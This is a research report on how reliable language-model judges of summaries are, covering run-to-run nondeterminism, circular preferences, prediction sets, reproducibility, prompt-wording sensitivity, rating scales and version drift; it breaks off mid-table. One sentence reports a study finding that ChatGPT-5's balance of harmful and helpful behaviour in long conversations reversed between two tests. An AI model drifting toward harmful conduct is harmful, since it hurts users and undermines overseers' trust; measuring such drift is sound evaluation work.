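Most researchers control sampling with a setting called temperature. The model gives every candidate word a raw score y, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

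p(i) = exp(y(i)/T) / Σ exp(y(j)/T)

Suppose a judge can only answer "4" or "3", with raw scores of 2.2 and 2.0. At a temperature of 1, it answers "4" 55% of the time. At 0.1, it does so 88% of the time, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. In theory, a judge at temperature zero always gives the same answer.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. In Yagubyan's test, the share of runs that went against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the temperature setting of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. Only one of the 11 judges was fully repeatable at temperature zero.

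The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1275, it rounds 1275.4 to 1275, and adding another 0.4 gives 1275 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1275.8, which it rounds to 1276.

A language model does an enormous number of such additions for every word. A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size changes from moment to moment with the number of users. The software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the order of the additions. According to a September 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), this is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers.

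The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model outputs. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word, so one changed word early in a judge's explanation can lead to a different verdict.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested the effect of batch size by running one prompt through Qwen3 8B in batches of varying size. In 50 trials, the model gave three or four different outputs, depending on the software component used. When the developers made the software split its sums the same way each time, every trial gave the same output. The change made the model about 34% slower on average. Researchers who run an open model themselves can use this method, but users of a hosted model depend on what the provider offers.

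Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, asked five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature zero. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15% between the best and worst run. GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about following directions, but for only 50% of college mathematics questions. Llama 3 8B gave identical results when the researchers ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, which fits the batching explanation.

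Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs tended to be less stable. A small numerical difference has less chance to grow in a short output. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), researchers sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five hosted models that return a choice with a probability. Four models made the same choice both times in every comparison, and the fifth did so in 96% of them. The probabilities often differed slightly, however, and for one of the four consistent models they matched exactly in only 36% of comparisons.

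*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on judges. Four hosted judges compared answers from ten chatbots with a fixed set of baseline answers, ten times at temperature zero. The table shows the chance that two runs disagree on the same comparison, for two collections of questions.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
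| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These rates may be slightly too low, because the cloud service could have returned some stored replies instead of computing new ones. They are also not directly comparable with Yagubyan's, because they count the pairs of runs that disagree, while Yagubyan's count the runs that differ from the majority. If eight of ten runs choose A and two choose B, Yagubyan's method gives a rate of 20%, while counting pairs gives 36% (16 of the 45 possible pairs).

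Gemini's average disagreement of 4.94% between runs came entirely from 12.5% of the comparisons, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Its verdict on the rest never changed in ten runs. If the comparisons that varied were mostly between outputs of similar quality, as Ayyagari assumes, the judge is least repeatable where a developer most needs its help to choose.

The effect on the ranking of the chatbots was smaller. Gemini put the same chatbots in its top three and top five in every run, although two chatbots in the middle swapped places. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Even if a judge gave the same scores every time, most neighboring ranks on Arena-Hard would still be uncertain, because 500 questions are too few to separate chatbots of similar quality.

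*MÖVE* (2026), which tests language models for German public administration, reached a similar conclusion after GPT-4o mini rated the same material ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the gap between good and bad models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

### Circular preferences

A judge can also contradict itself across different pairs. If it prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three fits its verdicts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for such cycles in SummEval. They took 30 articles with eight summaries each and had four judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) compare every pair on each of the four qualities.

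Averaged over all articles, 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a circle, but between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one circle, depending on the judge and the quality. The share of articles is higher because each article's eight summaries make 56 groups of three. A rate of 0.8% is therefore about one circle for every two articles, and 4.1% is more than two per article. With more summaries per article, the share of affected articles would probably rise even if the judge were no worse.

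In the worst case, Mistral's coherence verdicts for one article formed circles in 30.4% of the groups. Tossing a coin for every pair would give 25% on average, so the verdicts for that article were no more orderly than random choices.

Many circles probably involve summaries of nearly equal quality. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so the judge had to pick a winner even when neither summary was better. Gupta and Kumar tried ranking methods designed to resolve circles, but these did not consistently bring the rankings closer to the human ones. It is more useful to treat a circle as a sign that the judge can't tell those summaries apart, and to record a tie or ask a person.

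Circles can also help identify weak judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that some judges produced circles on SummEval much more often than others. Judges that its statistical model rated less reliable tended to produce more of them, with a correlation of 0.90.

### Prediction sets

Gupta and Kumar also asked how far a single score can be trusted. They used conformal prediction, which replaces the judge's score with a set of scores likely to include the human one.

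1. The judge scores summaries from 1 to 5 that people have already rated.
2. For each summary, the researcher calculates the gap between the judge's score and the average human score, rounded to a whole number.
3. The researcher sorts the gaps and picks one large enough to cover about 90% of them. With n summaries, it is the gap at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. For the 120 summaries used here, that is the 109th smallest.
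4. For a new summary, the prediction set contains every score within that gap of the judge's score.

If the gap is 1 and the judge gives a summary a 4, the set is 3, 4 and 5. If the gap is 2 and the judge gives a 3, the set is the whole scale, so it doesn't narrow down what people would have given. As long as the new summaries resemble the old ones, the sets will include the human score at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for each type of summary.

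The table gives the range across the four judges for both of the study's measures.

| Quality | Articles with a circular preference | Average number of scores in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 37–53% | 2.8–3.2 |
| Coherence | 33–50% | 3.0–4.5 |
| Consistency | 37–63% | 4.5–5.0 |
| Fluency | 53–67% | 4.8–5.0 |

For consistency and fluency, the sets covered nearly the whole scale. Random scoring could cause this, but so could a constant bias. Experts gave most SummEval summaries close to 5 on both qualities, so a judge that is always two points too strict would have large gaps and wide sets even if its scores were perfectly repeatable. Adding two points to each score would correct this bias.

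Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a judge's score when the set contains one or two scores and considering a human rating when it contains five. But their sets can't show which of two summaries with the same score is harder to judge. For a given judge and quality, the set covers all scores within a fixed gap of the judge's score, so its size depends only on that score. With a gap of 2, every summary that gets a 3 has a set of five scores (1 to 5), and every summary that gets a 5 has a set of three (3 to 5).

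The size of the set is a better guide to which qualities a judge scores poorly than to which individual scores are bad. Across all judges and qualities together, the correlation between set size and the judge's actual error was 0.58. Within single qualities, it was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and about zero for relevance.

### Rerunning G-Eval

Researchers who repeat an experiment usually change parts of its setup. Herserant and Guigue reran G-Eval on SummEval with two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in place of GPT-4. They ran both on their own machine with the default settings (a temperature of 1 for Gemma). Their study therefore tests whether the method works with other judges and settings, not whether the original figures were correct.

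The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The last column is derived from the differences that Herserant and Guigue report between their results and earlier ones.

| Quality | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Earlier value used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Fluency | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
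| Average | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

With both judges, Gemma and Qwen, the values for consistency and relevance were higher than the comparison values, and the value for fluency was far lower. Coherence held up with Gemma but not with Qwen.

Those increases may not be real, because the comparison values seem to be the wrong ones. They are identical to the values Herserant and Guigue use for UniEval, the smaller model trained for evaluation. Their average also matches UniEval's published 0.474, not the 0.514 that Liu and colleagues reported for G-Eval with GPT-4. Against 0.514, both reruns did worse overall, and most of Gemma's shortfall came from fluency.

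Open models in general seem to be weak at judging fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that their judges' agreement with the human experts on fluency was sometimes negative. GPT-4 did better in tests by Stureborg and colleagues, where its fluency scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.31 to 0.38 with the experts' scores. So the collapse probably has more to do with the judges or their settings than with fluency being impossible to rate.

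UniEval was easier to reproduce. Its correlations were within 0.04 of the earlier values on three qualities and 0.10 lower on fluency. Anyone can download the same trained model, without having to copy a prompt or choose a judge.

On one graphics processor, each run scoring all four qualities took about 4.4 hours with Gemma and 17.7 hours with Qwen, compared with 11 seconds for ROUGE. Five runs with Qwen would take more than three days, which helps to explain why many studies report only one run.

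### Obstacles to repeating a study

Herserant and Guigue cite a review of language processing research in which only 14% of exact reproductions succeeded. Studies that use language models as judges face several additional problems.

- Providers retire models. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one disappeared from the cloud service during the study. GPT-3 is no longer available either, so nobody can exactly repeat an experiment that used it.
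- Providers may withhold the probabilities behind a score. OpenAI did so for its best models, so Stureborg and colleagues could only approximate G-Eval's weighted scores by averaging ten random samples.
- Some models don't let users control the randomness. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has no temperature setting for users. The researchers ran it three times instead, and the overall success rate stayed close to 96%.
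- Papers leave out details. Herserant and Guigue couldn't exactly reproduce even the published ROUGE scores on SummEval, because the paper they followed didn't explain how it had used the several reference summaries for each article. An unpublished prompt causes the same problem for a judge, and the number of possible wordings is far larger.
- Studies measure agreement differently. SummEval's creators used Kendall's tau, the developers of QuestEval (another automatic measure) used Pearson's coefficient, and G-Eval and UniEval were tested with Spearman's. A tau of 0.42 and a Spearman correlation of 0.51 can describe the same scores, as they did for G-Eval.
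- Software may fail to read the verdict. In one of Ayyagari's trial runs, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict, mostly because the text ran on until it hit the length limit. Requiring a fixed reply format almost eliminated the problem. A study that silently drops such replies reports results for a different set of items.

### What should a study report?

Herserant and Guigue recommend publishing the model, the prompts, the temperature and any random seeds, along with how much the results vary. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times, reporting results from more than one judge, and stating which neighboring ranks the data can't separate. For studies that compare pairs, Gupta and Kumar suggest also reporting the share of documents with a circular preference. These proposals and the obstacles above suggest recording the following for a judge of summaries.

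- The exact version of the model, who hosted it and the dates of the runs, or the downloaded file and the software that ran it.
- The full prompt, including any checklist the model wrote for itself, the rating scale and the required reply format.
- The temperature and other sampling settings, the random seed, the length limit and the amount of reasoning allowed.
- The source documents, summaries and human ratings used, and the order in which the judge saw the summaries.
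- The number of runs, the rule for combining them, and the judge's agreement with itself, preferably in a chance-corrected form such as alpha.
- The number of unreadable replies and what the researchers did with them.
- The measure of agreement with people, the treatment of ties, and whether the figure applies to single summaries or whole systems.
- Every reply from the judge, in its original form.

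The saved replies are especially valuable when the judge is a hosted model, because other researchers can use them to recalculate the results with a different measure or look for mistakes even after the provider has withdrawn the model. To find out how the same judge would score a new summary, they must still be able to run the model.

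## How much do the wording and layout of the prompt change the verdict?

Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdict even when both versions ask for the same judgement. In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), 25 judges rated the coherence of 250 news summaries from SummEval using two wordings of the prompt. The median judge gave 24% of the summaries a different rating when the wording changed. Most of these ratings changed by only one point on the five-point scale.

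The wordings were very similar. One prompt began "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)". Another began "How coherent is the following text?" and gave the same scale. All versions asked for only a number, and none included the source document or a definition of coherence.

### Separating wording from random variation

Some ratings would have changed anyway, because many judges vary from run to run. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore gave each item to the judge four times, twice in each wording, and calculated the effect of rewording as follows:

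effect = agreement across the two wordings − agreement on the identical prompt

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, changed its rating for 83 of the 250 summaries (33.2%) when the prompt was reworded. It repeated every rating when the prompt was identical, so the changes came from the rewording alone.

The subtraction can hide the effect of wording when a judge's ratings vary a lot between runs with the same prompt. Suppose a judge gives a summary a 4 in 60% of runs and a 3 in 40% with one wording, and these shares are reversed with the other. The judge's most common rating has changed, but two runs with the same wording agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and two with different wordings agree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the measured effect is only −0.04.

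This happened with Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers sent it the items directly, the effect on coherence was −0.206. When they sent the same items through agent software, in batches of fifty and without control over the temperature, the effect shrank to −0.124, although agreement across the wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded a judge from a task's average if its own verdicts agreed less than 90% of the time on that task.

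They also needed a minimum size for an effect that matters. If p(k) and q(k) are the probabilities of rating k under the two wordings, the expected effect for one summary is:

effect = −½ Σ (p(k) − q(k))²

Apart from sampling error, the effect is never positive, and it is zero only if both wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. Almost any rewording shifts the probabilities slightly, so a nonzero effect proves little. The researchers set a minimum effect size of 0.02, or two verdicts in a hundred, but they did so after seeing the first judge's results.

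### Results for 25 judges

The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks, all from collections that people had already labeled. Only the coherence task uses summaries.

| Task | Judges counted | Average effect | Clearly larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: rate a summary from 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality: say whether a statement is correct | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference: choose the better of two chatbot answers | 20 | −0.045 | No |
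| Relevance: choose the more relevant of two passages | 24 | −0.034 | No |

The last column accounts for the 25 judges coming from only eight companies, with seven from Alibaba. Models from one company share training data and methods, so they may also share a weakness, and counting Alibaba's seven as independent evidence would exaggerate the certainty. If the researchers had treated all the judges as independent, all four tasks would have passed.

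Judges differed widely on coherence. The table shows seven of them.

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on identical prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 0.892 | 0.978 | −0.086 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.840 | 0.902 | −0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.828 | 0.990 | −0.162 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.736 | 0.916 | −0.180 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.704 | 0.976 | −0.272 |
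| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest effect, but Mistral Medium's ratings changed less often overall. The first column is the more useful one for researchers who want to know whether a colleague with a slightly different prompt would get the same ratings. The second column shows how much of the disagreement they could reduce by running the same prompt several times. (Opus 4.7 ran at its default temperature and the other judges at zero, which may explain some of its variation.)

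Bellibatlu and colleagues tested no OpenAI models, and most of their judges were small or mid-sized. Larger models did not consistently give more stable verdicts among the three sizes of Qwen3 they tested.

The effect on coherence was by far the largest, partly because coherence was the only task with five possible answers. A small shift can push a summary across any of the four borders between ratings on a five-point scale, while a yes/no question has only one border. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average effect on coherence shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. That is still about a third larger than the effect on factuality, though merging the ratings at a different point would have given a different figure.

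A judge that chooses between two answers can also look more stable than it is. If rewording the prompt lowers its probability of answering "yes" from 95% to 55%, it still answers "yes" at temperature zero. The small effects on preference and relevance therefore don't prove that judges are steadier on those tasks.

These figures measure how consistent the judges' ratings are, not how accurate they are. On coherence, even the most accurate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the experts' rounded average rating for 45.2% of the summaries, while answering "4" every time would have matched it for 34.8%.

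### Why the researchers withdrew their first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers criticised it. The paper had described its 75 items as coming from existing benchmarks, but they were hard-coded in the program. In every comparison of two texts, the correct one came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked accurate and perfectly stable.

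The earlier version also contained a reversed question. One factuality prompt asked whether a response was correct, and another asked whether it contained factual errors, so a judge that answered both correctly would say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The software compared only these words and recorded a disagreement, which inflated the measured effect of rewording for every judge.

The researchers noticed the fault because the share of changed verdicts was almost the same for every judge they tested. Real sensitivity to wording would vary between models, so the constant rate suggested that the test was causing the changes. In the rebuilt version, "yes" always means that the statement is correct. Converting the answers to a common form before comparing them would have kept the reversed questions, which also test whether the judge handles negation.

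The researchers had concluded from three judges, all from one company, that the task matters more than the choice of judge. The rebuilt version also drops that conclusion. With 25 judges, the task and the choice of judge matter about equally.

The comparison assumes that both prompts in a pair ask for the same judgement. Software confirmed that they allow the same answers in the same direction, but no independent readers checked that they mean the same thing. A judge might reasonably treat "accurate" and "factually correct" slightly differently.

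### Can a judge reduce the effect of wording?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from rigid scoring, and that the sensitivity falls when a judge does the scoring instead. They asked seven models questions from six test sets, wording the instructions in 12 different ways. They scored the replies both with rigid rules and with a judge that received the question, the correct answer and the reply.

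Rigid scoring rules can mark a correct reply wrong because of its form. If the answer key has "his brother" and the model writes "the man's sibling", a rule that counts shared words gives the reply no credit. A different instruction may lead the model to use the expected words, which raises its score even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

On school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across 12 wordings of the prompt when fixed rules were used to score its replies. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 when a judge scored the replies. Using a judge also made the ranking of four open models much more stable, raising the average rank correlation between wordings from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the scoring rules could recognise equivalent formulas, rankings were equally stable with and without a judge.

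Hua and colleagues had people check 600 replies from each test set. For 73% of the questions, the replies to the 12 wordings were either all correct or all wrong. The other 27% got a mix of correct and wrong replies, so some of the sensitivity to wording was real.

The two studies reworded different prompts. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions to the model being tested and kept the judge's prompt fixed. For summaries, this would mean varying "Summarise this article in one sentence". Bellibatlu and colleagues kept the rated text fixed and reworded the judge's instructions, which would mean varying "Rate this summary". A judge can recognise a correct answer in many forms and still rate the same summary differently when its own instructions change.

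The judge in Hua and colleagues' study also had an easier task than a judge of coherence, because it only had to compare each reply with a known answer, and there is no known answer for coherence.

JudgeSense counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement, and this rigid scoring could still have inflated its results. It did affect one result on relevance, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unreadable reply 33% of the time under one wording in the pair and 12% under the other. The researchers left that result out of the average. On coherence, unreadable replies made up at most 1% of any judge's total, so they can't explain the large effect there.

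### Do people change their ratings too?

Human raters might also respond differently to reworded instructions. To test this, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave ten people and five LLM judges the same instructions, with five wordings for each type of judgement. Other people had compared the wordings in pairs and rated how well they matched in the task they asked for, giving an average of 76 out of 100.

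The human ratings had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 across the wordings. The model judges' ratings had a kappa of 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but their kappa fell well below the human level when the prompt was reworded. The paper reports the average for reworded prompts as 0.24 in its text and 0.40 in its main table.

The study included SummEval, but the main table covers other tasks. Among these, verdicts were most stable when models checked whether an answer was supported by the evidence provided, which is much like checking a summary for factual consistency. The average kappa on this task was 0.69, but GPT-4o reached only 0.55 while Kimi K2.5 reached 0.90. Ratings of a conversation's overall quality were much less stable, averaging 0.26.

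Subasic and colleagues also found that an automatic measure of how similar two wordings are in meaning did not predict whether they would give the same verdicts. So researchers can't assume that two similar prompts are interchangeable, and have to test both on the same summaries.

Even smaller changes can matter. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typing errors or line breaks to prompts, or replaced a few words with synonyms. They used item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, to estimate each summary's underlying quality. For each version of the prompt, they measured how much the estimated quality varied among summaries with the same rating, then compared that variation between versions. They considered a relative difference of up to 0.10 acceptable.

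On SummEval, 11 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality met this standard. For consistency, GPT-4o had a value of 0.05 and GPT-4o mini had 0.92. These values can't be compared with the results from JudgeSense because they are not shares of changed ratings. The study's figures for measurement error also conflict. The text gives the reliability of SummEval ratings as 0.81 to 0.94, but the table has values as low as 0.55 for consistency.

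### Rating scales

Layout includes the rating scale, the number of qualities rated in one prompt and the material the judge receives. Stureborg and colleagues tested several of these choices on SummEval with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from 2023. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments are easy to repeat with a newer judge.

GPT-4 first rated the summaries on different scales. The table shows Kendall's tau between its ratings and the experts', averaged over the four qualities.

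| Scale | One rating, temperature 0 | Average of ten ratings, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5 in steps of a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

For a single rating, the 1-to-10 scale worked best, probably because it produces fewer ties than the five-point scale. Averaging ten ratings also breaks ties. It helped on the five-point scale but lowered the correlation on the finer scales, though the higher temperature may have caused some of that drop.

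GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made fewer distinctions than a scale from 1 to 100 allows. Most of their 64,000 ratings on this scale were between 70 and 100, and ratings below 60 were rare. The models also gave 90 and 95 far more often than numbers such as 92. People tend to prefer round numbers too, and the models may have learned this preference from human writing.

The best scale also depended on which quality the model was rating. Of the ten methods that Stureborg and colleagues compared, a single rating from 1 to 100 had the highest correlation for coherence (0.463) and the lowest for fluency (0.308).

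A finer rating scale can separate more summaries, but rewording the prompt can also change a rating more easily because the scores are closer together. The extra detail is probably worth it if the ratings are used to rank summarization systems, since small random changes largely cancel out in an average. A yes/no question is likely to be more consistent when each rating decides whether a summary passes.

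### Several qualities in one answer

When a judge rates all four qualities in one response, a high score for coherence can raise the score for consistency, because the model predicts each score from text that includes the earlier ones. Asking for each score in a separate prompt avoids this but costs more, because it means sending the article and summary four times.

When GPT-4 gave all four scores in one answer, its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. In effect, GPT-4's two scores measured the same thing. The fluent sentence about the captured whale could therefore get a high consistency score for its good English, despite its two invented facts.

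The correlation alone doesn't prove that the first score influenced the second, since GPT-4 might have given similar scores in separate prompts. A second experiment, with GPT-3.5, tested this more directly by changing only the position of coherence in the list of scores. The tau between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last. The decline is modest, but it is consistent with earlier scores interfering with later ones.

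Stureborg and colleagues recommend rating one quality per prompt. Researchers who can't afford the extra prompts could vary the order of the qualities, so that the same one doesn't always come first.

### Reasoning and temperature

Stureborg and colleagues found that the best temperature for a judge depends on whether it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. They averaged ten ratings from GPT-3.5 at each temperature. Without reasoning, agreement with the experts fell steadily as the temperature rose. With reasoning, agreement rose sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5 and then levelled off or fell.

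This is likely because sampling produces different lines of reasoning, which an average can combine. Without reasoning, sampling varies little except the score.

The best result with reasoning was no better than a single score at temperature zero without reasoning, which costs far less. This may not hold for newer models, many of which have specific training in reasoning.

The order of the score and explanation also matters. If the judge gives the score first, as in Stureborg and colleagues' standard prompt, the explanation can't improve it.

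### Leaving out the source document

In another experiment, Stureborg and colleagues removed the article and had GPT-3.5 rate the summary alone. The table shows Kendall's tau with the experts.

| Quality | With the article | Without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.346 | 0.291 |
| Consistency | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Fluency | 0.237 | 0.212 |
| Relevance | 0.330 | 0.183 |

Without the article, nobody can check whether a summary is consistent with it or covers the right points. Yet the judge's correlation with the experts' scores stayed at two-thirds of its earlier level for consistency and more than half for relevance. The judge was probably using other features of the text. For example, a summarisation system that writes clumsy sentences may also make more factual errors, so a judge that marks down clumsy writing will often agree with the experts on consistency. But it would miss the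 invented capture in the whale summary, because that summary is well written.

A moderate correlation with human ratings doesn't show that a judge has compared the summary with its source. A simple test is to remove the source and score the summary again. If the consistency scores hardly change, they don't depend on that comparison.

The correlation for fluency also fell slightly, even though fluency can be judged without the article. Stureborg and colleagues recommend including the article in the prompt for every quality.

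They combined their recommendations in one prompt, which included the source and asked for a score from 1 to 10 on a single quality, without reasoning. They ran it on GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of zero. They used a different dataset, which measures how many facts from a reference summary appear in another summary. The prompt did significantly better than their own version of G-Eval on news articles and chat conversations, but its tau on the news articles was only 0.220. Because they changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which changes helped.

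### How detailed should the instructions be?

Researchers often write a rubric, which describes what each score means. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested how much this helps, using eight datasets and prompts at three levels of detail. The first prompt only asked for a rating of quality, the second named the criterion (such as "coherence"), and the third added a definition and a description of each score. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings.

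| Judge and texts | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, all datasets | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 8B, all datasets | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Average of judges, SummEval | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Average of judges, creative stories | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but the full rubric added almost nothing, with an average gain of 0.007 on SummEval. This may be because coherence and fluency are common terms, and a large model's training data probably includes many texts that use them in the usual sense.

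The rubric helped more with the stories, where some criteria were less familiar. It also helped Llama 3 8B, a small open model, but the correlation for Phi-3, another open model, fell from 0.367 to 0.334 when Murugadoss and colleagues added the rubric.

Detailed instructions may make ratings less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Choi and colleagues tested this by having seven judges rate conversations on five qualities. By their measure, the more detailed prompt gave steadier ratings in 25 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, less steady ratings in nine and equally steady ratings in one. They did not repeat this test on summaries.

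Some definitions, such as that of "hallucination", are worth adding even when the average correlation barely moves.

### When should a verdict change?

Rewording a prompt keeps the criterion the same, but other edits change it, and then a different verdict may be correct. One way to tell whether an edit changed the criterion is to consider whether a careful person could answer the two prompts differently without contradicting themselves.

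If a summary correctly identifies an asteroid as Ryugu but the source doesn't name it, a judge can rightly answer "no" when asked whether the source supports every statement and "yes" when asked whether every statement is true. But the answer should be the same whether the prompt says "supported by the article" or "backed up by the article".

| Change to the prompt | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
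| Typing errors, line breaks or synonyms | No |
| "Is it correct?" becomes "Does it contain errors?" | The answer should switch between "yes" and "no", but its meaning should stay the same |
| A scale from 1 to 5 becomes 1 to 10 | The numbers should change, but not the order of clearly different summaries |
| The judge rates four qualities together instead of separately | No, if the definitions are the same |
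| "Supported by the source" becomes "true" | Yes, for true statements that the source doesn't support |
| The prompt now counts omissions as errors | Yes, for summaries that omit something important |
| A rubric settles a point that was unclear | Yes, for summaries that turn on that point |
| The source document is missing | The judge should say that it can't assess consistency |

Some experiments change the wording and the judging procedure at the same time. Yagubyan compared two prompts that he describes as equivalent, on ten questions with two judges, and the majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. But the second prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so the test can't show whether the wording or the procedure caused the new verdicts.

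Subasic and colleagues found that switching to an equivalent wording of the prompt can reverse the ranking of two models, so a researcher who chooses the wording after seeing the verdicts could choose the winner. It is safer to fix the prompt in advance or combine the verdicts from several wordings. Running five wordings costs five times as much as running one, but Subasic and colleagues developed a selective method that kept 86% of the gain in stability for about twice the cost of a single prompt.

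## What happens to the scores when the judge model is replaced?

The same prompt can produce different scores a month later if the judge model has changed, which is called version drift. If a summarisation system averages 4.1 in March and 3.8 in July, the two averages can't show whether its summaries became worse or the judge became stricter.

### Announced, silent and hidden changes

In the simplest case, the provider announces a new version under a new name. Researchers may switch by choice or because the provider withdraws the old version. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, judged news summaries with a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. By the time they published, OpenAI had replaced it with a June version.

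A provider can also change the model behind an unchanged name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) documented an early case in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They didn't test judging, but on the task of saying whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the numbers were prime, but the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all the numbers composite. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt still asked for it, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

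More recent models change in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for unannounced changes in 189 hosted models by sending each a short request every hour and recording the probabilities of the first word of the reply. A shift well outside the usual variation suggests that the model has changed. In more than four months, the study found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. Of these changes, 34 affected open models, whose weights anyone can download, so an open model stays the same only for people who run their own copy. A shift in probabilities need not alter a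 judge's verdicts.

Asking for a dated version of the model gives some protection against silent changes. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that a fixed name can't rule out such a change unless the provider also returns a fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced the reply. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) suspects that a dated version of GPT-4o changed silently, because an effect that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 appeared in none of eight runs in June. However, Liu reached the model through a reseller, and the effect returned in a later test that June, so the reseller may have been responsible.

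The third possibility is a change in instructions that the researcher can't see. A company that sells an evaluation service may add its own text to every prompt. If the company tells the judge to be stricter, scores will fall even though the model is the same. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a stricter scoring prompt shifted scores more for summaries than for chatbot replies.

### Three effects on the scores

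*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three effects of replacing a judge. The judges in that study rated proposals for machine-learning research, but the same effects are possible with summaries. The table illustrates them with invented scores for five summaries on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Summary | Old judge | New judge: all scores move together | New judge: the order changes | New judge: scores stop distinguishing the texts |
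|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
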